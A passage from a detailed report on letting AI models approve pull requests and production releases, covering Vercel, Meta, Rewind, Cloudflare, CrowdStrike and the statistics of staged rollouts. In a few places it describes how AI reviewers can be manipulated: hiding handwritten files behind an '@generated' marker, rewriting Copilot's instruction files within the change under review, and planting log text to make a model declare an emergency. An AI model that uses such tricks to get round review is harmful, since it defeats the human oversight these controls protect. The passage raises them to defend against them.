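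To reduce noise, Cloudflare removes some files before the AI reviewers see a change, including lists of exact library versions and most files with a marker such as "@generated" near the top. A dishonest author could add that marker to a handwritten file to hide it from the reviewers. If a model is the only approver, a deterministic check should send a change to a person whenever any part was hidden from the model.

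Besides looking for bugs, the system enforces Cloudflare's written engineering standards. Reimann reports in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* that by August 2026 it had flagged close to 230,000 breaches and withheld approval over almost 16,000 of them. New standards are advisory at first and can block a change only after Cloudflare separately decides to enforce them. For rules that a program can test exactly, Cloudflare has begun to replace the AI with ordinary code checkers, which return results in milliseconds.

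### Small changes and safe changes

Intercom refuses large changes because they are harder to understand and undo. Rewind, which backs up customers' data, thinks size is a poor guide to risk. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) gives the example of a 12-line database change that locks a huge table and takes the service down, whereas 3,000 lines regenerated by a tool may be harmless. Rewind's system still refuses changes of more than about 10,000 lines, on the grounds that no reviewer can take in that much.

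At Rewind, more than a dozen AI reviewers report findings, and ordinary code turns them into a verdict. That code always requires a person to approve changes to logins, permissions, encryption or the approval rules themselves. Because code decides the verdict, engineers can look up why a change went through, and no argument in a pull request can override those rules. A person must still merge any change that an AI wrote.

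About 40% of Rewind's pull requests qualified for AI approval in the first two weeks, including a one-week trial in which the system's decisions didn't affect merging. Many of these pull requests only updated the version number of one of the company's own libraries, which had already passed its own tests. People agreed with the system on about 99% of the approved changes that they also reviewed, but this is less impressive than it sounds because reviewers rarely request changes. Reviewsaur, which sells review software, studied 77,949 merged pull requests in *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) and found that only 1 in 23 ever received a request for changes. A system that approved everything would have agreed with those reviewers about 96% of the time.

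Customer.io, which makes marketing software, lets AI approve over 60% of its pull requests. Bates explains in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that the system first rates a change's complexity by its size and structure, then raises the rating if the change touches a risky area such as permissions. Tests and rollback plans increase the system's confidence in a complex change but don't lower its complexity rating. Changes to architecture and infrastructure go to human reviewers.

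A language model can catch problems that fixed checks miss. In one case, a developer needed to send a user's ID and activity count to an outside service. The code passed its tests, but the data object it sent also contained the user's name and email address, which the service would have stored. The model noticed this by tracing the object back to its definition.

Bates reports more than 500 AI-approved pull requests over three months without a production incident. With a sample of 500, the true incident rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Median merge time fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes, but the first figure covers all pull requests and the second covers only those the AI approved.

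### What review products are allowed to do

Many companies will buy an AI reviewer instead of building one, and they should check whether it approves changes or only comments on them. GitHub's Copilot only commented until recently. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (GitHub, 1 September 2026) announced a preview in which Copilot's approval can count toward the approvals required to merge a pull request. The setting is off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and new commits cancel an approval.

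According to GitHub, Copilot reads its instruction files from the branch under review, so the author of a change can rewrite the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request. This makes new instructions convenient to test but undermines separation of duties. Administrators should leave the instruction files off the list of files Copilot may approve, so that a person must approve any change to them.

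The findings of Anthropic's Code Review product neither approve nor block a pull request, according to its documentation, *Code Review*. A failed review doesn't block a pull request either, so a company that depends on the product has to check that the review ran. Reviews take 20 minutes on average and cost $15 to $25. When Anthropic introduced the product in March 2026, it said that approval was "still a human call". Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's own pull requests that got substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%.

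Companies are moving towards automated approval. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, reports that in November Anthropic launched a beta of Claude Ship, another set of agents that review pull requests. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Sonar describe ways to automate approval while people still review risky changes. It also reports that PyTorch, an open-source machine learning project, now lets an AI reviewer approve its maintainers' pull requests. The system, GreenLight, is modelled on RADAR, which excluded open-source code.

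### When nobody has read the code

If one engineer writes a change and another reviews it, two people have read the code. That number may fall to one if an AI agent writes the change and a person reviews it, and to zero if a model also approves it. The 497 Intercom pull requests that AI both wrote and approved may not have been read by anyone, although the engineers who gave the agents their tasks may have read some of the code.

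Losing the shared knowledge that comes from human review matters more when colleagues could have learned something from the change. Deleting dead code teaches them little, but the team will need to understand a new way of charging customers when it breaks. Based on a network analysis they don't publish, Adams and colleagues say the loss of shared knowledge at Meta is acceptable for now because RADAR's changes differ from those people usually review. The argument is plausible for clean-up work, but it gets weaker as the automated share grows towards Customer.io's 60%.

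Human review may also spread less knowledge than its defenders assume. Reviewsaur found that 62% of approvals contained no words, and that one person gave 40% of the approvals in a typical project. Reviewers who write nothing may still have read every line, and Reviewsaur sells quizzes about code changes, so it has an interest in the finding. But in a team where one person approves nearly everything, review mostly teaches that person. Replacing human review there would reduce the team's knowledge less than in a team that shares the work, but the team would no longer have a colleague who knows the whole codebase.

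Letting AI models approve simple changes may later weaken the reviews that people still do. Unfamiliar files take longer to review, and reading simple changes is one way to stay familiar with the code. If engineers see only the difficult tenth of changes, they will have more time for each but may understand the surrounding code less. None of these companies has measured this effect.

RADAR's option of merging a change first and having a person read it later preserves some of the benefit of human review without delaying the work, but people can easily put off a review when nothing depends on it. Written standards such as Cloudflare's also help because they record rules that used to be scattered across chat threads and people's memories, but they don't record why someone chose one design over another.

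A team could also track how many current employees have written or reviewed a change to each part of the code in the past six months. When fewer than two have, a deterministic check could send every change in that part to a person until more people know it.

### Which changes the evidence covers

The published results say a lot about routine changes and almost nothing about the ones that companies worry about most.

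| Type of change | Evidence for AI approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-up by bots with a good record | Hundreds of thousands of changes at Meta, mixed with other low-risk ones | Nobody compared AI and human approval on similar changes |
| New versions of a company's own libraries | Two weeks at Rewind | Very few cases |
| Small product changes | Hundreds at Intercom and Customer.io | Too few to rule out rare but serious failures |
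| Large features and new architecture | Almost none | The systems refuse them or send them to people |
| Logins, permissions, encryption and audited accounts | Almost none | Companies with published rules mostly exclude them |
| Deliberately harmful changes | None | The results count accidents, and a hidden back door may cause no incident or revert |

The results in the first three rows justify letting a model approve such changes if the company has good tests and can revert changes quickly. A company without these safeguards can't assume it would get the same results, because all the systems described here rely on other checks to catch some of what the model misses. Where possible, the approving model should also differ from the one that wrote the code, because a model may miss the same problems when reviewing code as when writing it.

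The companies that publish their rules for AI approval have mostly excluded login code, so the lack of reported failures is weak evidence that AI can approve such code safely. A company that wants to automate those approvals would have to gather its own evidence, starting by planting flaws in pull requests that can't merge and checking whether the AI catches them.

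## Approving a release to production

Merged code can't harm customers until it reaches production, the machines that serve them. The release is therefore the last chance to stop a bad change that a reviewer or a model let through. During the release, engineers also see for the first time how the change behaves under real traffic, which they can't learn by reading the code.

### Seven decisions behind one signature

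A manager who signs off a release answers at least seven questions, and a computer can look up several of the answers.

| Decision | Who can take it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Is this build the reviewed code? | Deterministic check | A digital signature |
| Did the tests pass? | Deterministic check | Test results for this exact build |
| May it go out now? | Deterministic check, with a person for exceptions | The freeze calendar and the list of open incidents |
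| How fast should it spread? | Person, once for each type of release | Its reach, and how easily someone can undo it |
| When should it stop? | Deterministic check | Error rates in the old and new versions |
| Should the old version come back? | Deterministic check, or a person if the release changed stored data | Whether the old version can still read the data |
| What should customers hear, and from whom? | Person | Contracts, the law and what went wrong |

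To record which code a program was built from, the build system computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the finished program and uses a secret key to sign the fingerprint and the code version together. Production machines run only programs with a valid signature. The signature proves where a program came from but doesn't show that it is safe, and anyone who controls the build system can sign any program. A freeze calendar lists the dates when nobody may release, such as the week before Christmas at an online shop.

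A language model can probably help most with deciding how fast to roll out a release. It could notice, for example, that a change deletes a database column the old version still needs, so rolling back would fail. A risk score like Meta's could also identify releases that should go out more slowly. The company should let the model or the score slow a release or call in a person, but not shorten the standard schedule.

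### The evidence on change advisory boards

For decades, many companies put these questions to a change advisory board (CAB), a committee from outside the team that made the change. The best-known evidence against such boards comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a Google research programme that surveys people who build and run software. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* found that respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers at delivering software if a board or senior manager had to approve significant changes. It found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

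One sentence in that report seems to contradict this. It says earlier research found that heavyweight approval was "negatively correlated" with failure rates, which would mean fewer failures. This is probably a mistake, because the same page also cites that research as finding no such benefit. *Accelerate* (2018), a book by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, also found no correlation between external approval and the failure rate, as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

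DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to release less often and in larger batches. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault. A team that releases changes one at a time will have a serious fault in 1 release in 100, on average, and will know at once which change caused it. If a monthly board meeting leads the team to release 200 changes together, the chance that the batch contains at least one fault is about 87%. The expected number of faults is the same, but each takes longer to find because any of the 200 changes could have caused it, and undoing the release also removes the changes that worked.

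The 2.6 figure comes from a survey, so it can't establish how much approval boards slow a company down. Companies with fragile old systems may both perform badly and require boards. The failures may also have led to the boards, since DORA notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. Still, the survey gives little reason to think that boards prevent failures.

The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Implementing technology change* analysed more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. Change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none that year. About 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. Major changes are harder, so the higher rate doesn't show that the boards did harm.

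The two figures limit how good the boards could have been. Out of 1,000 major changes, a board that approved 900 would have let through about 34 that caused incidents. Even if all 100 rejected changes would have caused incidents, the board would have missed 34 of the 134 harmful changes, or 25%. If only half would have caused incidents, it would have missed about 40%. A board that approved more than 90% would have missed a larger share. These estimates assume the approved changes failed at the average rate for major changes, and they leave out problems that engineers fixed before the meeting.

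The FCA also found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had fewer incidents, so its data don't support abolishing oversight. The FCA suggests that many boards act more like "flight control", keeping changes from colliding with each other, which is useful and doesn't require a vote on every release. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends keeping boards for coordination, for improving the process, and for business decisions such as whether to accept more risk to launch sooner. Colleagues would review each change, backed by automated tests.

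### What DORA's later reports add

DORA's 2024 survey linked every 25% increase in AI adoption to an estimated 7.2% increase in instability, meaning failed changes and unplanned repairs, and to a 1.5% fall in software delivered. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that people who used AI more delivered more software but still had more instability. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to a larger volume of changes passing through weak tests and slow feedback. This explanation is plausible, but the survey measured how much people rely on AI at work and did not measure whether an AI model approved their releases.

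The base rate of failed changes also varies widely in the 2025 survey. About 17% of respondents reported a rate of 4% or less, while 38% reported one above 16%. A company in the second group has far more to gain from a better release check than one in the first, and would probably gain even more from better tests.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) warns that testing and change approval must scale with the volume of AI-written code, or the time developers save will be lost waiting for them. Automated checks can scale this way, unlike a board that meets weekly, but checks run before a release can't cover everything that happens in production.

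### Staged release as an experiment

A staged release replaces much of the prior approval with measurement of how the new version performs in production. The system sends a growing share of requests to the new version, perhaps 1%, then 10%, then 50%. At each stage it compares how often the new and old versions fail, and either widens the release or sends everyone back to the old version. It should compare them over the same period, so that a busy evening or a broken network affects both.

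The comparison needs enough requests to tell a worse version from bad luck. Let p be the old version's error rate, and suppose the team wants to notice if the new version doubles it. The number of requests each version must handle is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p + 2p) / (2p − p)² ≈ 24 / p

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling of the failure rate. If 1 request in 1,000 normally fails, each version needs about 24,000 requests. The old version should then produce about 24 errors, and a faulty new one about 48. At a service with 1,000 requests a second, 1% of the traffic is 10 requests a second.

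| Normal error rate | Increase to detect | Requests per version | Time at 10 requests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Doubling | 2,400 | 4 minutes |
| 0.1% | Doubling | 24,000 | 40 minutes |
| 0.001% | Doubling | 2.4 million | 2.8 days |
| 0.1% | One tenth | 1.6 million | 1.9 days |

In the 40-minute case, the faulty version causes about 24 extra errors before the system stops it. Releasing it to everyone for the same 40 minutes would cause 2,400.

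Small services can't copy this schedule. A service that receives one request a second would take 28 days to collect 24,000 requests in a 1% stage. Sending half of the traffic to the new version cuts that to about 13 hours, but exposes half of the customers to any faults in it.

Teams also tend to watch many measurements. If a system checks 20 independent measurements, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it will stop a harmless release about 64% of the time. Lowering each risk to 0.25% brings the total back to about 5%, but raises the number of requests needed from 24,000 to about 45,000. Checking the same measurement repeatedly as data arrive also makes false alarms more likely, and needs a similar correction. Without these corrections, engineers get used to false stops and start overriding them.

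### Faults that error rates can't show

Some of the worst faults don't produce errors during the test. Suppose the new version fails to release some of the memory it uses, and loses 10 megabytes an hour on machines with 2 gigabytes to spare. It will crash after about eight days, long after the release has reached everyone. Leaving one small group of machines on each new version for longer, and checking the trend in memory use, can catch this.

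Data corruption can go unnoticed for longer than failures that raise the error rate. A payment page that records euros as dollars still reports every payment as successful, so its error rate doesn't rise. A deterministic check that compares the day's recorded payments with the bank's totals would find the mistake, but rolling back to the old version wouldn't repair the records.

Security flaws are the hardest to catch after a release. If a password reset link never expires, no honest customer sees an error, and the flaw stays hidden until an attacker tries an old link. More traffic doesn't expose such flaws, so the checks for them have to come before the release.

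A short rollout stage also tests a release only against what customers do during that stage. A release that passes on a Tuesday may still break the job that sends invoices at the end of the month.

### Gandalf, an automated release judge

Large cloud companies rarely have just one release under way. If machines start to crash, the cause may be any of several updates, or a faulty batch of disks. Microsoft built Gandalf to sort this out for Azure, its cloud service. In *Gandalf* (2020), Li, Cheng and colleagues describe how it decides whether a release should continue:

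1. It collects signs of trouble, such as crashes, from across the service.
2. It matches them to current releases by place and time, looking for faults on machines that have just received an update.
3. It ranks the releases by how likely each is to have caused the faults.
4. A statistical classifier judges whether the damage is serious enough to stop the release.

After 18 months in use, Gandalf had a precision of 92.4% for updates to the machines that run customers' programs, so about 1 stop in 13 was a mistake. Its recall, the share of bad releases it caught, was 100%. For the software that manages those machines, precision was 94.9% and recall was 99.8%. A false stop delays Microsoft's release, so it is sensible to accept some false stops in order to catch nearly all bad releases.

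The recall figures cover only the bad releases that Microsoft knew about. The researchers say the 100% means that no bad release caused a high-impact outage in Azure's computing service. That is impressive, but it doesn't rule out less severe damage. The researchers were also measuring their own company's system.

Gandalf doesn't use a language model, and comparable figures for a language model that controls a release are hard to find. The nearest products are agents that diagnose failures after an update and propose or carry out a repair. Playtech's *Inteligența artificială scrie cod în câteva minute, dar poate crea probleme*, a Romanian news article, describes one from DataAgent, a company that hasn't presented independent results for the savings it promises. A language model may be useful for explaining why a release stopped, which requires reading logs and code, but it has no obvious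 advantage in comparing error counts.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that runs deep inside Windows. The company regularly sends out small content files that describe new attack techniques. On 19 July 2024, one of these files put more than 8 million Windows machines into a loop of crashes and restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

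The new file relied on 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the 21st, it read memory it was not allowed to access, and Windows crashed. An automated validator should have rejected the file but had a bug. Earlier files of the same type had accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never needed to read it. Sologic, a company that investigates the causes of failures, notes that the tests never included a file that required a specific value for that input.

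CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* gives the grounds for releasing the file: tests from March, trust in the validator, and the success of four earlier files. Four successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of more than 50%, and all four files avoided the faulty field.

A human approver would probably have passed the file too, because the validator had passed it and the record was clean. CrowdStrike released it for the same reasons. To object, the approver would have had to know that Falcon supplied 20 inputs and then count the fields in the file. An engineer who had written that part of Falcon might have done so, but not reliably for every file.

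A much simpler test, loading the file on a few ordinary Windows machines and using them normally, would very likely have crashed them. A staged release would also have exposed the fault, even with a tiny first group, because a crash is much easier to see than a doubled error rate. CrowdStrike sent the file to all customers at once because it wanted to respond quickly to new attacks. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists additional deployment layers and acceptance checks among the fixes.

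The damage was also hard to reverse. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but a machine that keeps crashing may never stay up long enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online on 29 July, ten days later. A person could have made a difference by asking whether files that can crash Windows should ever go to everyone at once, but they would have had to ask when CrowdStrike designed the process, long before that file existed.

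### Amazon's outages of early 2026

Amazon's case is harder to judge because the company disputes much of what newspapers reported. In March 2026, its shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours after what Amazon called an erroneous "software code deployment". The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for an engineering meeting about this and other outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes the note as describing a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and reports that it listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. According to the Financial Times's *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the note also said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

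Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it has no such requirement. It said that the meeting was a regular weekly one, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. Amazon blamed the AI-related incident on a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far, according to a public correction quoted in Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. The engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

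The two accounts may be closer than they seem, because the note could have described a plan that Amazon dropped or a rule for one division. Until Amazon publishes the note or someone documents the rule in use, the reported sign-off requirement remains disputed and isn't evidence that human approval worked or failed there.

A senior engineer who remembered that the wiki page was out of date could have stopped the change at once, but one who checked the change against the same page would have approved it. The published accounts of the six-hour outage don't describe the faulty code in enough detail to tell whether a senior engineer would have caught it.

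A sign-off rule based on AI assistance would also pick the wrong changes for review. A senior engineer would have to approve a harmless AI-written code comment but not a handwritten change to the checkout page. According to Amazon, the main failure was that a single mistake could spread so widely. Limiting how far a change could spread would have reduced the damage whether the mistake came from an AI tool, a wiki or a tired engineer.

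### Emergency releases

If a flaw is exposing customer records, a 40-minute stage means 40 more minutes of exposure. Many companies therefore have a separate route for urgent fixes, with fewer checks, and some overuse it. At the firms the FCA studied, emergency changes usually made up 3% to 5% of the total, but some firms classed almost 20% of their changes as emergencies.

About 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident, slightly less than the 1.6% for all changes. The FCA points out that an incident was often already open when the emergency change went in, so staff may not have recorded another. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that skipping checks is safe.

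DORA recommends making the normal process fast enough for emergencies. Staged release allows this, because a larger first stage collects evidence sooner. At 1,000 requests a second, a new version that receives 1% of the traffic takes 40 minutes to handle 24,000 requests, while one that receives 10% takes four. The same number of customer requests is at risk before the check has enough data, but any delay in stopping the release then affects ten times as many requests, and slow faults have less time to appear.

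People still need an override, for instance when the system that runs the checks is broken. The override should skip waiting times and freeze dates but keep the signature check. Without that check, an attacker who can provoke an emergency could put unreviewed code into production. Two people should have to agree to use the override, it should expire within hours, and someone should run the skipped checks the next day. A model may suggest that an emergency exists, but it shouldn't be able to declare one, since an attacker could trigger a false declaration by planting text in a log.

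### Releases that still need a person

A staged release can replace prior approval only if going back to the old version undoes most of the harm. It doesn't when a faulty update can stop devices from starting, as CrowdStrike's did, or when customers who installed a faulty version of an app don't update it. For such releases, a person should check that the first group to receive the release is small, that someone has tested the repair on a machine that won't start, and that there is a reason to go ahead despite the remaining risk.

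Changes to customer data can also be hard to reverse. If a release merges duplicate accounts, restoring the old program doesn't separate them again, and restoring yesterday's backup deletes today's orders. Engineers can often make such a change reversible by writing the new data alongside the old for a few weeks. Whoever is responsible for the old data then needs to approve the later step that deletes it.

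A release can also commit the company legally, for example by changing prices or terms of service, or by adding a feature that collects health data. Such changes may be technically trivial, and a staged release may run without technical problems even though it breaks a promise to customers or a contractual notice period. A model can flag wording that looks like a commitment, but only someone with authority to bind the company can agree to it.

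Software can post a notice telling customers that a service is down. A named person should approve any text that admits fault, promises compensation or informs a regulator, because these statements have consequences that cannot be undone.

Companies seem divided over how far to let AI act when a problem is already affecting customers. Playtech cites a 2026 report by PagerDuty, which sells incident-response software, in which 44% of the organisations surveyed required human intervention when AI repaired problems that directly affect customers. A repair is also a release, made under pressure, so it should go through at least the same staged test as the change that broke the service.

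## Handing a decision over in stages

A staged release limits the harm a bad version can do before someone notices. A company can introduce a model approver the same way, giving it more authority only while its results stay good. The team should decide beforehand which results would stop the handover, because after months of building an approver, people will be tempted to explain away bad ones.

### Four stages

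The threshold in this table is the level of risk or confidence at which the approver may act alone.

| Stage | Entry test | Stop or step back if | Who may change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The decision suits automation, and the approver does well on old cases | It misses harmful cases of a kind it should catch | The team that builds it |
| Visible verdicts | Its miss rate on fresh cases is below a preset limit | Staff successfully dispute too many verdicts, or start to miss more planted cases themselves | The same team, which logs every change |
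| Enforcement for the safest class | Staff disputes have uncovered no serious misses, and someone has tested switching the approver off | Bad approvals reach a preset number, or one does serious harm | The owner of the affected systems and someone outside the building team, together |
| Widening | The last class stayed within its limits for a set period | The new class reaches its own limits | The same two people |

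Testing an approver on past cases is a first step that takes little effort. Rewind ran a simulation on about 3,000 past pull requests before building its approver, to estimate how many it would approve, where it would disagree with people and what it would cost. But a test on old data can't establish how well an approver will handle current work. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a risk score for releases during live events at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service. The score caught 78.8% of the risky changes in past data, and the researchers plan to run it in shadow mode next.

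Agreement with human reviewers is a weak test of whether an AI approver is ready to make decisions. North reports that Rewind required 90% agreement before its approver could leave shadow mode, but reviewers so rarely request changes that a system approving everything might have passed. Rewind's approver also posted its verdicts on pull requests during the shadow week, so reviewers could see them before deciding. A fairer test hides the verdicts from reviewers and counts how many harmful items the approver lets through.

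There may be too few harmful items for a useful count, especially in a SOC. OpenAI tested the safety of Auto-review, a model approver for its coding agent's actions, partly on artificial cases because its own traffic contained too few dangerous ones. A team should also test the final version on cases it didn't use for tuning, because adjusting the instructions until the results on one batch look good will make the score on that batch too high.

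When staff can see the model's verdicts, they can point out information the model lacks, such as that a harmless-looking script runs the payroll. They may also defer to the verdicts because of automation bias, so their agreement at this stage is even weaker evidence that the model is right than it was in shadow mode.

Enforcement should begin with the safest class of items, where a wrong decision does little harm and is easy to undo. In a SOC, that might be one type of alert about one kind of laptop. The team should then expand the approver's role one change at a time. If it adds a new class and a new model in the same week, it won't know which caused a rise in errors.

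Ona, which sells tools for coding agents, uses AI to approve low-risk pull requests and has strict rules about who may change how it does so. *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) explains that engineers can't classify their own changes as low-risk. The Head of Product Design and Engineering must approve any change to the criteria or the model's instructions, and replacing the model counts as a material change to the policy. Stark reports large gains in speed but doesn't report how often changes were reverted, so Ona's results don't show whether the policy keeps bad changes out.

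Anyone on duty should be able to pause the AI approver or make it stricter, but loosening it should take two people, at least one of whom gains nothing from faster approvals.

### Vercel's experiment

Vercel, a company that hosts websites, followed these stages closely and published its stopping limits. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes the experiment, which covered a codebase that receives more than 400 pull requests a week. The codebase contains Vercel's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and customer dashboards. Every pull request used to need a person's approval and took an average of 29 hours to merge once it was ready for review.

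Vercel now has a version of Google's Gemini model read the changed lines, title and description of each pull request and give it one of two labels:

- **High risk** covers logins, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure. A person must approve these changes.
- **Low risk** covers styling, tests, documentation, restructured code and features that are switched off. These can merge without a person.

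The model has to quote lines from the change before it gives a label. This is meant to ensure that the label is based on the code and not on the author's description. Each assessment costs about five cents.

Two hard rules override the model. A pull request that changes 100 or more files always counts as high risk, and changes to files on a protected list always need a human reviewer. Newcomers' pull requests never get automatic approval, and if the model fails or returns an invalid answer, the change goes to a person.

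The rollout had three phases:

1. The model labelled every pull request, and nothing else changed. The label appeared only as an informational check. Vercel spent about three weeks adjusting the instructions until the labels met its accuracy targets.
2. The model posted its label and reasons as a comment. Engineers could click "Incorrect?" to dispute it. When Vercel agreed with them, it added the case to its tests.
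3. Low-risk pull requests got automatic approval. Authors could still ask for a review.

Before the experiment started, Vercel decided to end it if the revert rate rose above 5.1% (the usual rate was 1.7%) or rollbacks rose above 7.2 a week, both three times the usual rate. Vercel would also end the experiment if the team turned against it.

None of that happened, and Vercel made the system permanent. It reports that 58% of pull requests now merge without a human reviewer and that the average merge time has fallen from 29 hours to 10.9. A few very slow changes probably account for much of the average, because the median was 2.3 hours for changes that people reviewed and half an hour for those that skipped review.

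The 58% is hard to reconcile with another of Vercel's figures. During enforcement, people still chose to review 43% of low-risk changes, so at most 57% of all pull requests could have skipped review, even if all of them were low risk. The two figures presumably cover different periods.

Reviewers also gained time for risky work. Their load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and large high-risk changes got a first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7. The share of reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. This rise is encouraging, but the model's warning comments may have prompted reviewers to mention security more often.

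Vercel argues that it gave up very little, because 52% of its earlier reviews "produced nothing". In those reviews, the reviewers approved without a comment, which doesn't prove that they were careless. The 18% of approvals that took under five minutes are better evidence of neglect, although five minutes is long enough to check a small wording change.

During the experiment, one change to how the site redirects visitors was rolled back after an incident. The classifier had labelled it high risk, and a person then reviewed, approved and merged it. Phamous and colleagues conclude that the classifier caught the dangerous change and the human let it through. The classifier was right to send the change to a human reviewer, but it only rates how risky a kind of change is, and nothing in the account suggests that it detected the fault. A high-risk label protects customers only if the reviewer then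 catches the mistake or a staged release limits the damage.

### What 671 clean merges can show

In the experiment, engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and 2 (0.39%) of the 513 that people reviewed. Phamous and colleagues say that skipping review "made no measurable difference".

None of the 671 unreviewed changes was reverted, but by Vercel's method the true revert rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. That supports Vercel's claim that the rate is below 1%. It doesn't establish that unreviewed changes are as safe as reviewed ones, because 0.6% is about one and a half times the rate for reviewed changes.

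The result could also be luck. If unreviewed changes had a true revert rate of 0.39%, the chance of seeing none in 671 would be

(1 − 0.0039)⁶⁷¹ ≈ 7%

Even this treats 0.39% as exact, although it is based on two reverts and the true rate for reviewed changes could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.4%. If review made no difference and the two reverts were spread at random over all 1,184 changes, both would land in the reviewed group about 19% of the time.

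Vercel would need about 6,000 changes in each group, reviewed and unreviewed, to have an 80% chance of detecting that skipping review had doubled the revert rate from 0.39% to 0.78%. This estimate uses the same formula that sets the size of a staged release. With 58% of 400 weekly pull requests skipping review, the unreviewed group alone would take about six months to reach that size.

The reviewed and unreviewed changes wouldn't be comparable even in a larger sample, because each change's author chose whether to ask for a review. Authors probably asked more often when they were unsure, which would make the reviewed changes riskier from the start. Vercel could fix this by requiring review for a random half of the low-risk changes.

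A team should count a change as clean only after a fixed period without problems, such as 30 days, because a change merged on the last day of the experiment has had less time to go wrong than one merged on the first day.

Counting reverts also misses the errors that matter most for security. Vercel's classifier labelled 92% of security changes as high risk and missed the other 8%. If 20 of the 400 weekly pull requests concerned security, one or two a week would get the low-risk label and could merge unread unless the protected list stopped them. Nobody reverts a change because of a vulnerability that nobody has found, so several new security flaws could be merged without causing a single revert.

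The classifier's default label may add to this. Vercel tuned the classifier to prefer false alarms, but it labels a change "low" risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the code. Tsegai and colleagues' triage agents similarly closed alerts because a search had found nothing. Adding a third label, "unsure", to Vercel's classifier would send such changes to a person.

### Setting a limit that can stop the handover

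Vercel was right to publish the limits for stopping its experiment, but they were too loose to protect low-risk changes. The limit on reverts was 5.1%, three times the usual rate of 1.7% for the whole codebase, including its riskiest parts. That limit was about 13 times the rate for reviewed low-risk changes, so engineers could have reverted 34 of the 671 unreviewed changes without stopping the experiment.

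The rollback limit was also slow to trigger. It was set at 7.2 rollbacks a week, three times the usual rate of 2.4. If the usual rate had doubled, chance variation would have pushed the count over the limit in only about one week in nine.

A better limit is based on the normal revert rate for the class of changes the approver handles. If engineers normally revert 0.4% of low-risk changes, 500 changes should produce about two reverts. The team could, for example, decide to stop at the sixth revert in a block of 500.

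| True revert rate | Expected reverts in 500 | Chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (normal) | 2 | 2% |
| 1.2% (three times normal) | 6 | 55% |
| 2% (five times normal) | 10 | 93% |

At 5.1%, the team would have to wait for the 26th revert.

People can also check the count every day under this rule without raising the risk of a false alarm. The count within a fixed block can only go up, so checking it more often doesn't change whether it reaches six. For more complicated measurements, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes statistical methods that stay valid no matter how often someone checks or when they stop.

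If no limit is set in advance, almost any result can look acceptable. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCTIC, a Meta system that helps authors review their own changes. It infers what the author wanted, measures how far an AI agent's code departs from that, and points to the lines that most need attention. Meta introduced these features one by one in spring 2026 before letting some authors merge without a colleague's review.

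Engineers reverted 0.33% of the self-reviewed changes, compared with 0.17% of standard ones. Maddila and colleagues call this "within acceptable bounds for an early-access system", but they don't give the bounds or say how many changes the 0.33% covers. If it was one revert in 300 changes, the doubling may be chance. It could also be a real warning, because only changes that passed ARCTIC's checks qualified for self-review, and those should have been safer than average. If Meta had stated a limit on the revert rate and a minimum number of changes for judging it, readers could tell which explanation it had reason to believe.

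### Checks after the handover

Once an AI model decides alone, the company stops learning what a person would have decided. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, analyses a similar problem for teams that build products on language models. A team can use automated tests to decide which product changes to ship, which to drop and which to try on real users first, but it then measures the effect on users only for the last group. If the tests stop predicting what users want, the results from that group can look the same as before. Schultzberg recommends taking a random share of the changes that the tests would ship or drop and trying those on users too.

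For a model approver, that means a person reviews a random sample of approved items, ideally without knowing that the model approved them. The 43% of low-risk changes that Vercel's engineers chose to have reviewed can't serve as this sample, because someone who wants to slip a bad change through won't ask for a review.

The sample size depends on what the company wants to claim. If it checks 300 approved items and finds none harmful, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of approved items are harmful, by the same 3/n rule that applies to testing an approver.

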